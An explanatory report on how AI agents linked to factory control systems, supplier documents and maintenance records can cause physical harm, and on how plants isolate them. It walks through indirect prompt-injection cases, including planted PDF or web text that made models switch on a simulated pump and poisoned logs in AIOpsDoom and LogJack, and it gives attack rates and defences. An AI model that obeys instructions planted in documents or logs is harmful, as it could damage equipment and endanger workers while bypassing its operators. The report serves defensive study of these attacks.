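# AI Agents Connected to Factory Control Systems and Maintenance Records: Physical Consequences and Isolation

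## How a factory is controlled and where AI agents connect

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads information, chooses an action, calls a software tool to carry it out, and reads the result. Manufacturers now connect agents to supplier correspondence, maintenance records and production databases, and a few connect them to the systems that run equipment. These connections put physical safety at risk as well as data. An agent may act on a false record, on an instruction hidden in a document, or for an intruder with a stolen login, and the result can be a stopped line, a spoiled batch, a broken machine or an injured worker. How far the effects spread depends on the systems and safeguards between the agent and the machine.

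Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes many of the differences between OT and IT to the direct effect that logic running in OT has on the physical world. A scorched batch of syrup, unlike a wrong invoice, cannot be reversed. OT once ran in isolation, on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. Plants then adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and networks so that business systems and remote staff could reach the equipment, which removed much of that isolation. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide in January 2026.

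### A heated tank

Suppose a tank of syrup has to stay at 70 °C. A sensor measures the temperature, and a valve admits steam to a heating jacket around the tank. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the process. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer connected to both, repeatedly reads the sensor and adjusts the valve to hold the syrup at the target temperature, called the setpoint. An operator can watch the temperature and change the setpoint on a screen called the human-machine interface.

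Engineers call one round of the PLC's work a scan. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark of what AI agents can do with access to PLCs, describes a scan as reading inputs, evaluating the control logic using stored values and the operator's settings, and sending new commands to the actuators. In the tank, the sensor reads 66 °C. The logic compares 66 with 70 and computes a wider valve opening, the valve moves, and the syrup warms. The next scan starts from the new reading, and as the temperature nears 70, the logic gradually closes the valve. Engineers call this a closed loop because each scan's output changes the next scan's input. A PLC typically completes many scans a second.

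The PLC uses only the sensor reading and the setpoint to control the syrup's temperature, and either can be wrong. If the sensor drifts and reads ten degrees low, the PLC heats the tank until the reading is 70, but the syrup is really at 80 and the screen shows nothing wrong. If somebody enters a setpoint of 90, the loop heats the syrup to 90 with every component in working order. Plants therefore fit separate protection, such as an interlock that cuts the steam above a fixed limit whatever the PLC commands or, on more dangerous processes, a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves.

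### From the tank to the head office

A real plant has hundreds of such loops and a good deal of software above them. The Purdue model, which dates from the 1990s, is the usual map of these systems. It runs from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Security people still use it, partly because it shows that changes at lower levels have more direct physical effects.

The model can also be used to sort uses of AI. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, with seven partner agencies, published guidance on AI in OT that includes a table of established and potential uses at each level. The version below is condensed, with the heated tank added.

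| Purdue level | What runs there | In the tank example | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, steam valve | Source of data for training predictive models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC that holds 70 °C | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
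| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory systems (SCADA), operator screens | The screen with the setpoint | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Manufacturing execution systems, historians | Months of temperature readings, today's sequence of batches | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Business IT | Customer orders, purchasing | Language models and agents for business workflows, analysis of OT data alongside IT data |

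A supervisory system, or SCADA, is software that operators use to monitor and command many controllers at once. A historian is a database of time-stamped measurements. Production scheduling happens at two levels. A business system at level 4 holds the orders and the weekly plan, and a manufacturing execution system at level 3 turns the plan into a sequence of batches on a particular line and records what the line made.

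The maintenance system is harder to place in the model, and the agencies' table has no entry for it. It holds equipment histories, work orders and spare-part records. Many companies run it on the business network because purchasing and accounting also use it, but its records describe equipment at the bottom of the model. *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems* (Maldeniya, 2026) describes manufacturers connecting automation and business systems so that they can check maintenance recommendations against operating constraints. Maintenance records can also affect equipment without any network link to the PLC, because technicians carry out the work orders. If a clerk at level 4 enters an order to replace a drifting temperature sensor, a technician changes a device at level 0, but if a clerk deletes the order, the drifting sensor stays in place.

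### How an agent works

*PLCBench* breaks a tool-using agent into a model, a prompt, a set of tools, a runner, and a history of the interaction. In each turn, the model selects one action. The runner, which is ordinary software, checks and executes the action, then adds the result to the history for the model's next turn. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches the turn limit. The model only produces text, so it can affect things outside itself only when the runner executes a tool call.

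NVIDIA, the chip maker, has published a design for an agent that analyses plant alarms, which illustrates the loop. When an alarm arrives with its sensor data, the agent gathers the history, the relevant playbooks and similar past cases. It runs specialist tools, such as an anomaly detector or a text scanner for paper playbooks, then returns an observation, a hypothesis about the cause, a remedy and a recommended action. For a low-temperature alarm on the syrup tank, it might pull a week of readings from the historian, find in the maintenance system that the steam valve stuck last March, and recommend an inspection.

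To reach the historian or the maintenance system, the agent needs a tool connector, which is software that lets it read from or write to another system. The connector translates the model's request into a query or command that the other system accepts, and it normally uses a login with certain permissions. Sight Machine (2026), an industrial software company, links its agents to their tools with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. With read-only connectors, the alarm agent can only inform people. With a connector that creates work orders, the same model can send a technician to the tank, and with one that writes setpoints, it could heat the syrup. A buyer therefore learns little about what a product can do to the plant from knowing only which model it uses.

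An agent differs from a PLC in two ways that matter for safety. First, a PLC's logic returns the same command for the same inputs and stored values, but an agent may respond differently to the same inputs because engineers usually build randomness into a language model's output, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out. Second, a PLC takes in numbers, while an agent also takes in text. Text from a supplier's document enters the same history as the agent's instructions. This exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read.

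### Four degrees of connection

Companies use the word "agent" for software with very different powers over a plant. There are four degrees of connection: reading exported data, writing to business records, proposing changes to controls, and changing controls directly.

An agent that reads exported data works on copies of plant information and produces reports or answers, so it cannot alter anything by itself. The Dutch-market maintenance software company Ultimo describes one example in *Industrial Maintenance Teams Get Digital Workers* (2026). A team leader at the door maker Berkvens says AI summaries save each team lead 30 to 60 minutes at the start of the day and agree with the team's own analysis more than 95 percent of the time. A person has to notice the cases where they differ.

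Letting agents write to business records is a larger step than it sounds. Interloc Solutions (2026) launched agents in August for IBM Maximo, a maintenance system common in heavy industry. The agents interpret service requests, create and update work orders, and recommend who should do the job, with human approvals and an audit trail. Such an agent could draft or amend the order to replace the tank's sensor. Ultimo lets its agents take "non-disruptive" actions alone and sends higher-risk decisions to a person, but it does not specify which actions belong in each category. Postponing a sensor inspection by a month disrupts nothing that day, but it might have more serious consequences than any other edit in the system.

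The chemical company Evonik's Oxeno business runs AI-based process models at plants in Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions within seconds as the feedstock changes. Operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything. The models combine machine learning with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates; they are not language models. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 percent after operators got a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the drop. Evonik is also developing automated transfer of the results to the control system, which would remove the operator's review unless the company adds a step for it.

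Some software already changes controls directly. Rockwell Automation (2026) describes an application that its partner Actemium built for a large producer of frozen french fries. The application continuously chooses which combination of compressors, condensers and evaporators to run in the refrigeration plant, and applies that choice itself. The producer's energy efficiency has risen by 17 percent, worth an estimated $130,000 a year per site. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes an example outside manufacturing, in which Aramco and the control-system maker Yokogawa put agents in control of part of a Saudi gas plant. The agents learned by trial and error in a simulator. Yokogawa then introduced them one subsection at a time and left the plant's safety and interlock functions intact.

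Neither company mentions a language model in these systems, so they are not evidence that language-model agents can run a plant. Engineers can test a refrigeration optimiser against a bounded set of equipment combinations. It doesn't read email, so nobody can mislead it with a sentence in a message, though a false sensor reading might mislead it. Language models that control plant equipment are mostly a research subject. Xia, Jazdi, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart built a framework in which language-model agents interpret events, write production plans and control operations on an automation system (*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

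### What manufacturers had connected by late 2026

Agents are common in maintenance departments, at least as trials. MaintainX, which sells maintenance software, surveyed 2,234 maintenance and operations leaders in the United States and Canada for a report in May 2026. It found that 58 percent used AI, and 59 percent of those users, or about a third of the whole sample, were using or testing agents. The figure doesn't separate working deployments from trials or show what the agents are allowed to change. Food Engineering's *Agentic AI*, a December 2025 article based on interviews with software suppliers, found that agents served mainly as assistants and that human operators did not yet trust them with total control.

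GE Appliances (2026) reported the largest count from a single manufacturer, announcing in April that it had used Google's Gemini Enterprise to deploy more than 800 agents across manufacturing, logistics and supply chain. Employees can build these agents with little or no code, so many of the 800 are presumably small. The documented factory uses involve reading data. Agents analyse shift data and write summaries, and staff query the production database in ordinary language. The company's statement describes no agent that changes a machine setting.

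GE Appliances' Supplier Collaboration Agent, introduced in 2025, handles communication with more than 600 suppliers of service parts and automates inquiries about order status. The company attributes a 25 percent cut in backorders to it. The agent goes beyond reading exported data because it exchanges messages with outside companies, any of which could have a compromised mailbox. GE Appliances does not specify whether the agent also updates order records, and so writes to business records in the full sense.

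One AI system at GE Appliances, separate from the 800 agents, does stop machinery. At the company's Roper plant in Georgia, cameras trained to catch mistakes monitor the assembly lines. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) reports that if a camera detects the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music. The system's only direct control over the line is to stop part of it. That is usually the safe action, though the company's head of manufacturing told NPR that a halted line costs $300 to $500 a minute.

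NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint (FOX) is a reference design, a plan that others build from. It centres on a "factory manager" agent that monitors plant data and directs specialised agents and machines. When NVIDIA announced FOX in June 2026, it called four Taiwanese manufacturers the first to deploy such agents, but its own details show that three of them were still building or adopting their systems. Foxconn was using the blueprint to build a system that gives managers answers and action plans, and its 80 percent improvement in root-cause analysis time was a projection. Pegatron was building an agent to coordinate material transport and inspection, and Wistron was adopting the design for its circuit-board lines.

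In November FOX was still in early access. In the example that NVIDIA (2026) published that month, an optical inspection machine raises an alert about a faulty circuit board. An agent examines the board, another arranges for a robot to carry it to rework, and another investigates the cause and writes a report recommending a correction. In this example, the agents only propose changes to the production process, but they dispatch the robot themselves. NVIDIA demonstrated the robot step with its simulation software. Developers who use FOX define which decisions need an operator's review, so each factory chooses how closely to connect the agents.

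Advantech, the fourth manufacturer, provides the clearest documented case of an agent of this kind directly controlling equipment. An energy agent in its own factory, built on NVIDIA's software for language-model agents, compares production schedules with camera feeds and uses the SCADA system to control heating, ventilation, air conditioning and lighting (Advantech, 2026). NVIDIA writes that Advantech has "deployed" the agent, but Advantech calls it a pilot and projects a 10 percent energy saving "upon full deployment". A second agent watches the assembly line but only produces recommendations and shift reports. Advantech credits it with a 12 percent productivity gain in about six months.

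Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial control equipment, uses the most ambitious wording for the agents it announced in October with NVIDIA and the computer company HPE. They run on computers inside the plant and, in Chemical Processing's summary, are to "recommend or initiate" corrective actions. The wording covers both proposing a change and making it. Schneider Electric (2026) uses similar pairs for all three of its first agents, including a cybersecurity agent that "recommends or executes" responses and an energy agent that "recommends or implements" adjustments. Both capabilities have only been announced so far. The customer in the press release, the pulp and paper producer CMPC Chile, has used Schneider Electric's system for monitoring the health of control equipment for three years. The agents are a "future introduction" there, and CMPC's manager expects people to keep control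 of critical decisions.

Other suppliers have limited their agents to recommendations, at least for now. Emerson (2026) builds its agents into the control-system screens of power and water plants, where they make recommendations and operators stay in command. Sight Machine, which previewed its agents in April, starts them in recommendation mode and lets a manufacturer later extend their authority to "directly control specific settings or steps".

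Most of these systems fit the table from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which places predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, potentially working on data exported from the OT network. Agents that summarise shifts, write to suppliers or draft work orders match the description of language models. Evonik's models and the refrigeration optimiser are predictive models and sit at lower levels. The exceptions are Advantech's pilot, which acts through a level 2 system, and the announced products from Schneider Electric and Emerson, which bring agents into the control environment. The agencies were describing typical practice in late 2025, and during 2026 suppliers offered to move language models to lower levels. The same guidance warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

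A Purdue level describes only where software runs, so the degree of connection is needed to describe what the software can change. An agent on an office server at level 4 that can write to the SCADA system through a connector has more power over the syrup tank than an agent that runs on a computer beside the tank but can only read the temperature.

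## How text in supplier documents and maintenance records can direct an agent

An agent that can send commands to plant equipment acts on its model's output, which depends on the text the model has read. The manufacturer's engineers write some of this text, and the rest comes from suppliers, contractors, machines and strangers. An attacker can plant an instruction in this text, a technique called indirect prompt injection, without logging in to the agent or contacting its user.

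### One context for requests and documents

Suppose a technician asks an agent to summarise a supplier's bulletin about the steam valve on the syrup tank. The model works from a single text, called the context, which contains the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent, a description of each tool, and the technician's request. After a tool call fetches the bulletin, the runner adds it to the end of the context.

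The model receives the technician's request and the sentence in the bulletin as text in one sequence. Labels mark where each came from, but the labels are also text, and how much weight a model gives them depends on its training. In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, the pseudonymous OT security blogger veganmosfet (2025) printed the exact context that one agent sent to its model. In the format of a small Qwen model, the result of a tool call appeared under the label for the user's own messages, and only an inner tag showed that a tool had produced it.

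Ordinary software, such as a database program, can take commands and data through separate channels, so a customer who registers under the name "delete all orders" does no harm. A language model takes both through a single channel. Developers also train it to follow instructions, because that makes it useful, and an instruction in a bulletin looks much like one from a technician.

If the bulletin contains an instruction to raise a setpoint, the model may make a second tool call, to the connector that writes setpoints. The runner receives a well-formed call with a valid login, and the call doesn't show whether it resulted from the technician's request or the bulletin's text. Developers can't just forbid agents to act on what they have read, because ordinary work depends on it. For example, an agent that reads a work order has to look up the spare part listed in it.

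### Who writes what the agent reads

Technical writers, translators, distributors and website operators all handle a supplier's manual before the plant downloads it. An engineer may check the part numbers and torque values before filing it, but hardly anyone reads 400 pages looking for a sentence that doesn't belong, and a reader would not see one written in white text on a white page.

The supplier may also have a motive to influence the agent. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what a provider can achieve by writing only the text attached to its own offering, without changing the public facts or seeing the customer's private information. The assistant was GPT-5, and other models played the customers. Instructions in the provider's text raised the share of customers who authorised its offering by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on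 the test environment. The study tested personal assistants, but an agent that compares spare parts from catalogue pages is in much the same position.

Anyone who knows an email address can send a message to it. Mail filters check the sender, links and attachments for known threats, so they can miss instructions to an agent written in ordinary English.

Employees and contractors write technicians' notes, but an intruder with a stolen login to the maintenance system can write them too. A supervisor closing a work order usually checks that the job is finished and the hours are right, and reads the free text much less closely. The notes also stay in the system, so an agent may retrieve a sentence typed six years ago whenever the same pump fails.

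Software routinely copies outside text into machine-generated logs, so they are less safe than they look, even though no person composes them. A log may include the username from a failed login or the address a visitor typed in a bad web request. Logs grow far too quickly for anyone to review each entry before an agent reads it. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, Seymour points out that attackers write a large part of the logs that security agents read.

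An instruction in a blocked request can still reach an agent through a log. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a demonstration by the company Tenet Security in which a security tool blocked a request but recorded it word for word. An agent later read the record and carried out the instruction in it. Eye Security found a related weakness in OpenClaw, an agent product that reads its own logs when troubleshooting, because those logs stored text from outside requests unchanged. The agent flagged the planted text in Eye Security's test, and OpenClaw's maintainers have patched the weakness.

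An attacker has fewer ways to insert instructions into a PLC's alarm log, because the controller usually records a message from a fixed list with some numbers attached. Operators' comments on alarms are free text, though, so they can contain instructions.

### A summary that switched on a pump

The clearest demonstration with plant equipment, all of it simulated, is *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, July 2025). It connected the Claude Desktop assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to a mock-up of Siemens's WinCC supervisory system through an open-source MCP server that could read and write control values.

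In the scenario, an engineer used the same assistant for the supervisory system and for email. The engineer received an email with a PDF that looked like a request for a salary review but also contained an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to switch on a pump. When the engineer asked for a summary, the assistant produced an ordinary summary of the salary request and also called the tool that started the pump.

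No confirmation box appeared because the engineer, tired of the prompts, had earlier clicked "always accept" for write commands. That click approved all later write commands, regardless of the reason or the text that prompted them. The approval still applied when the engineer began a task unrelated to the plant.

The machine damage described in the post is fictional. One author tested one model, since superseded, on a mock-up, and did not report how many attempts failed. On a real pump, control logic or an interlock might have blocked the start. The test does show that the attack needed no bug in the connector, which executed a valid request. Untrusted text and a tool that could act were enough, whereas stealing data also requires a way to get the data out.

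In November 2025 veganmosfet tried the same idea on six models, using a home-made agent, a mock supervisory system and a web page with invisible text. All six switched on the pump, even though the agent had standing instructions to prefer read-only commands and the write tool's description included a warning that the tool controlled real industrial equipment. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, to OpenAI's GPT-5. One planted text worked on all four open-weight models, GPT-4o needed a different one, and GPT-5 took considerably more effort.

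The follow-up extends the result to more models but doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. veganmosfet kept rewriting the text for the models that were harder to attack until an attempt succeeded, and the agent had no permission checks. GPT-5 later apologized and offered to switch the pump off again, but such a response is not a safeguard.

### Plausible advice works better than orders

Experiments that do give rates come from IT operations, where agents read logs and tickets to diagnose faults in computer systems. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues built an automated attack called AIOpsDoom, which simulates an outsider who can use only the target's public interface, such as its website. The outsider sends faulty requests, and the target logs the errors along with some of the text in the requests. Once enough errors accumulate,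 an alert starts the agent, which reads the logs to find the cause.

The planted text contains a false cause and a harmful repair, such as reverting to an older software version with a known security hole. The team ran five trials of each combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, for a total of 180. The agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair in 90 percent of the trials.

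The team then placed a harmful repair after ten standard injections, such as those telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. All ten failed, even against the setup that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54 percent of these runs and ignored it in 43 percent. The false repair advice had worked because the log supplied the cause and remedy the agent was looking for. A false record that contains no instructions can mislead an agent in a similar way.

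Agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in its explanation. A reviewer would have seen a correct local detail and perhaps trusted the recommendation more.

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, found that agents that run computer networks were also more likely to follow an attacker's text when it sounded plausible. Each scenario gives the model a task and one document, such as a ticket, an alert or an extract from a procedure, and the model chooses one tool. Three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each faced 80 attacks, and together they chose an unsafe action in 82.5 percent of the 240 cases. The rate was 67.5 percent for blunt commands and 97.5 percent for text claiming that a manager had approved the change, or that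 a vendor or an emergency required it.

### The model, its task and the surrounding text

Models vary widely in how often they follow the same planted commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 texts in realistic cloud-service logs and gave them to eight models that could run commands to fix problems. Each model saw each text five times, and the test software intercepted the commands. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2 percent of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 53.8 percent, GPT-4o in 52.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

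The agent's assigned job mattered almost as much. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not to execute fixes, Llama's rate fell to 30 percent and Gemini's to 1.9 percent. None of the other six exceeded 0.6 percent.

A model can score zero in this count and still behave unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but in 19.4 percent of trials it issued some other dangerous command after reading the log. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one text as suspicious, removed the revealing web address, and issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

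Shah's control texts may matter more to a maintenance department than the attacks. These ten logs contained no planted instructions, but some recorded completed repairs. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44 percent of the control trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18 percent. A maintenance history consists largely of completed repairs, so an agent could issue a dangerous command without any attacker if it reads "raised the steam limit to clear the blockage" as a job to do again.

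The amount of other text around the planted entry also changes the result. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, five small open models summarised security logs. A search step first retrieved the entries that seemed relevant, and the model saw only those. The attacker wanted the summary to direct staff to the attacker's own email address. This succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1 percent, but the average conceals a wide spread:

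| Log entries in the batch | One poisoned entry | One entry disguised as a security event | Repeated poisoned entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% (never retrieved) | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% | 1.2% |

In the two cells marked "never retrieved", the poisoned entry didn't reach the model, so the zeros aren't evidence that the model resisted it. In three other cells (the single entry among 50, and the disguised and repeated entries among 100), the poison reached the model in every run but succeeded at most 1.2 percent of the time. The surrounding entries seem to have diluted it. A factory can't rely on this effect, because a question about one pump may retrieve only a handful of notes, which is closer to the top row.

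Repeating entries didn't help the attacker in the small batches. The Emerging Evaluations Project suggests the models treated the repeated entries as noise. It also warns against choosing a model by its breach rate alone, because the most resistant of the five, Phi-3 Mini, may just be worse at following instructions, including the analyst's.

### What carries over to a factory

These rates measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. GPT-4o adopted the attacker's repair in 96 percent of its AIOpsDoom runs, nearly twice its rate in *LogJack*. Pasquini and colleagues tailored the planted text to each application and counted any recommendation that matched the attacker's aim, while Shah counted only exact copies of the planted command. The summarisers in *The blind sentinel* had no fault to repair, and the attacker's text sometimes never reached them. *NetInjectBench* used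 much weaker models than a large manufacturer would probably buy.

None of the four experiments included a factory's maintenance system, a supplier's manual or a machine. The mechanism still applies to factory agents, because any agent that reads documents into its context is exposed to it. Plausible advice would probably keep its advantage too, because maintenance records are full of genuine remedies, part numbers and references to approvals, and a false remedy would be hard to spot among them.

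A public website logs text from anyone who visits, whereas a maintenance system usually accepts text only from people with an account. An attacker would therefore often need a supplier's mailbox, a contractor's login, or a document that an employee is likely to upload. These experiments also end when the agent recommends something, chooses a command or writes a summary. In a plant, a technician, an operator or an interlock may still stop a command before it reaches the machine. Shah makes a related point about IT, describing the *LogJack* results as an upper bound for agents with more limited tools.

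### Training models to resist

Developers train models to prioritize instructions from operators and users over text in documents, and newer models are harder to manipulate. In the AIOpsDoom experiment, 84 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, compared with 96 percent against the older GPT-4o. Models released in 2026 do much better in tests reported by their developers, but those tests differ from the AIOpsDoom experiment.

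Anthropic reports the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that describes its tests of the model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that analysed the card, attackers who adapted to the model's defences in coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

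According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking injections, and the card gives this decline little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The headline and the criticism can both be accurate, because Mythos 5 led on Gray Swan's benchmark but, according to Anthropic's card, ranked between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

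Even a low attack success rate matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 0.41 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would have about a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An outsider can easily send 200 emails. General benchmarks also don't test a particular plant's connectors, prompts and documents, so a good score may not hold there.

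*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of that system card, identifies accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. The finding comes from general tests of behaviour, not the injection benchmark, but false authority also worked best in *NetInjectBench*. Better training can make a model more suspicious of the sentence "the shift manager has approved this" in a maintenance record, but the model still can't verify the claim from that text, because the evidence is in a separate approval record.

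### Warnings, filters and cleaned logs

The simplest defence is a warning in the agent's standing instructions that documents are evidence and have no authority. In *NetInjectBench*, such a warning cut the rate of unsafe actions from 82.5 to 25.6 percent. Repeating the warning after the document brought the rate to 21.7 percent, and marking where the document began and ended brought it to 18.3 percent. The most effective defence that relied on a language model was a second call to the same model, which judged the proposed action without seeing the document, but the rate was still 10 percent.

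Those averages combine models that performed very differently. After the plain warning, Llama3.1-8B chose an unsafe action in 3.75 percent of attacks and Qwen2.5-7B in 63.75 percent. A manufacturer that changes its model can't assume the old warning will still work.

Input filters are separate programs that scan text and flag likely injections. Pasquini and colleagues tested three on the AIOpsDoom texts. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15 percent. In *LogJack*, Microsoft's filter and an open-source classifier each caught one text in 32, and Google's Model Armor caught none. All of these filters flagged the same texts when Shah removed the log formatting around them. The filters appear to detect an injection on its own but miss it among timestamps and error codes.

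None of the three filters in the AIOpsDoom tests flagged any clean text, so using a filter has little downside and may stop crude attacks. But passing a filter is weak evidence that a maintenance note is safe, because the most effective planted texts resemble repair advice. A filter strict enough to block repair advice would also block the notes the agent needs to read.

Pasquini and colleagues had far more success by removing outsiders' text altogether. Before the agent goes into service, their AIOpsShield sends a marker string through every public input it can find and notes where the marker appears in the logs. Once the agent is in service, the shield replaces any text in those positions with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads the entry. AIOpsShield stopped every AIOpsDoom attack. In 36 runs on ordinary faults, the agent succeeded 17 times with the shield and 18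 times without it.

This method works because logs follow templates, and a stranger's username seldom helps to explain a fault. It should also suit alarm lists and other machine records in a factory, which have a similar structure. Technicians' notes, however, have no template. A technician would write "valve sticks when cold, tap the housing" in the same free-text field that an attacker would use, and an agent that cannot read that field misses the most useful part of the record.

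## How false records and faulty sensors mislead an agent

A maintenance note can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. If it records that a pump got a new bearing in October when it didn't, there is nothing for a filter to block or a well-trained model to refuse. The agent reasons correctly from the false date and reaches the wrong answer. An intruder with a stolen login can forge such an entry, but tired workers probably make far more of them by mistake.

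### Ordinary ways for a record to be wrong

If a technician replaces the bearing on the syrup tank's circulation pump but logs the job against the identical pump beside it, both pumps' records will be wrong. The neighbouring pump's old bearing will appear to be new, and the new bearing will appear to be overdue for replacement.

Wrong part numbers and torque values cause damage later, when somebody follows them. Someone who orders a seal using a part number from an old edition of a manual may get one that fits the housing but softens in hot syrup. If two digits are swapped and a bolt torque of 54 newton-metres is recorded as 45, the bolt may be tightened too little and vibrate loose. Some entries were once correct but are now out of date, such as a pressure limit for a valve the plant has since replaced.

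Skipped maintenance is harder to spot when its work order has been closed, because supervisors follow up on open orders and hardly anyone checks closed ones. Suppose the production line couldn't stop on the night of an inspection, and the technician closed the order anyway to keep it off the overdue list. The maintenance system now shows a completed inspection and schedules the next one for a year later.

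Factories had bad records long before they had agents, but a technician at a pump may catch an error by hearing the bearing grind or seeing rust on a part recorded as two months old. An agent that works only from the database cannot check the records this way.

### The 18-month-old bearing

An invented example shows how much one date can matter. Engineers often describe the life of a wearing part with a Weibull distribution, which has a shape parameter and a scale parameter. A shape above 1 means the risk of failure rises with age. The scale is the age by which about 63 percent of parts have failed.

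Take a bearing with shape 3 and scale 24 months. The chance that it survives to an age of *t* months is exp[−(*t*/24)³]. To plan maintenance, the agent needs the chance that a bearing which has already reached age *a* will fail in the next 12 months:

$$P = 1 - \exp\left[\left(\frac{a}{24}\right)^3 - \left(\frac{a+12}{24}\right)^3\right]$$

The bearing is really 18 months old, but a false record gives its age as 2 months. With *a* = 2, the expression in the brackets is 0.001 − 0.198, and *P* is about 18 percent. With *a* = 18, it is 0.422 − 1.953, and *P* is about 78 percent. Over shorter periods the two ages differ even more in proportion:

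| Chance of failure within | Recorded age, 2 months | True age, 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8% | 22% |
| 6 months | 3.6% | 44% |
| 12 months | 18% | 78% |

Suppose the plant shuts down once a year for maintenance and replaces any bearing with more than a 30 percent chance of failing before the next shutdown. The agent calculates 18 percent, leaves the bearing off the list and cites the replacement date as its reason. A supervisor who checks the arithmetic will find it correct and approve the list. The pump then goes back into service with nearly an 80 percent chance of breaking down during the year.

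A more capable model would make the same mistake, because the error is in the age *a*. If the shape were 1, the false date would be harmless, because the chance of failure would be 39 percent at either age. False dates do the most harm on parts that wear out, which are also the parts that plants replace by age.

### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

Sensors, like people, can give an agent false data. In November 2026 the Swedish news site etn.se reported on an experiment at the research institute RISE in which AI agents oversaw a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill. The agents had to monitor the drying, diagnose faults and request corrections within preset limits. A humidity sensor then gradually began to give false values. None of the models tested identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged.

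Drift is hard to see because each reading is close to the one before it. If the kiln's controls use the drifting sensor, they cancel out the drift in its readings, as in the syrup tank, so its chart can look perfectly steady. The signs of trouble then appear elsewhere, perhaps in a vent that opens a little wider every day.

The article doesn't name the models, give the number of runs, or compare the results with those of a human operator or an ordinary drift detector. The experiment therefore shows that this failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told etn.se that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. That matters for assigning blame, because an agent with one humidity reading and nothing to compare it with would be in the same position as an engineer with one gauge.

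RISE is working on ways to attach context to industrial data, including what each sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and its reasonable range. An agent needs this context because a reading of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but alarming in a cooling system. The work is part of the OTTO project, which has 11.8 million kronor from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova and runs until April 2029, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026). Even with this context, an agent may miss a slowly drifting sensor, which can spoil a load of timber while every reading stays within the reasonable range.

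### Agents notice error messages more than wrong values

Tests outside industry suggest that the kiln result is not an isolated case. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and controlling a vehicle, and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty run. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8 percent.

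The 58.8 percent figure overstates how well the agents detect faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials in which Kraishan had injected no fault. Some of those reports were correct, since the test environments produced some genuine errors. The rate at which models noticed faults was 9.3 percentage points lower in the versions that reason at length before acting than in the standard versions.

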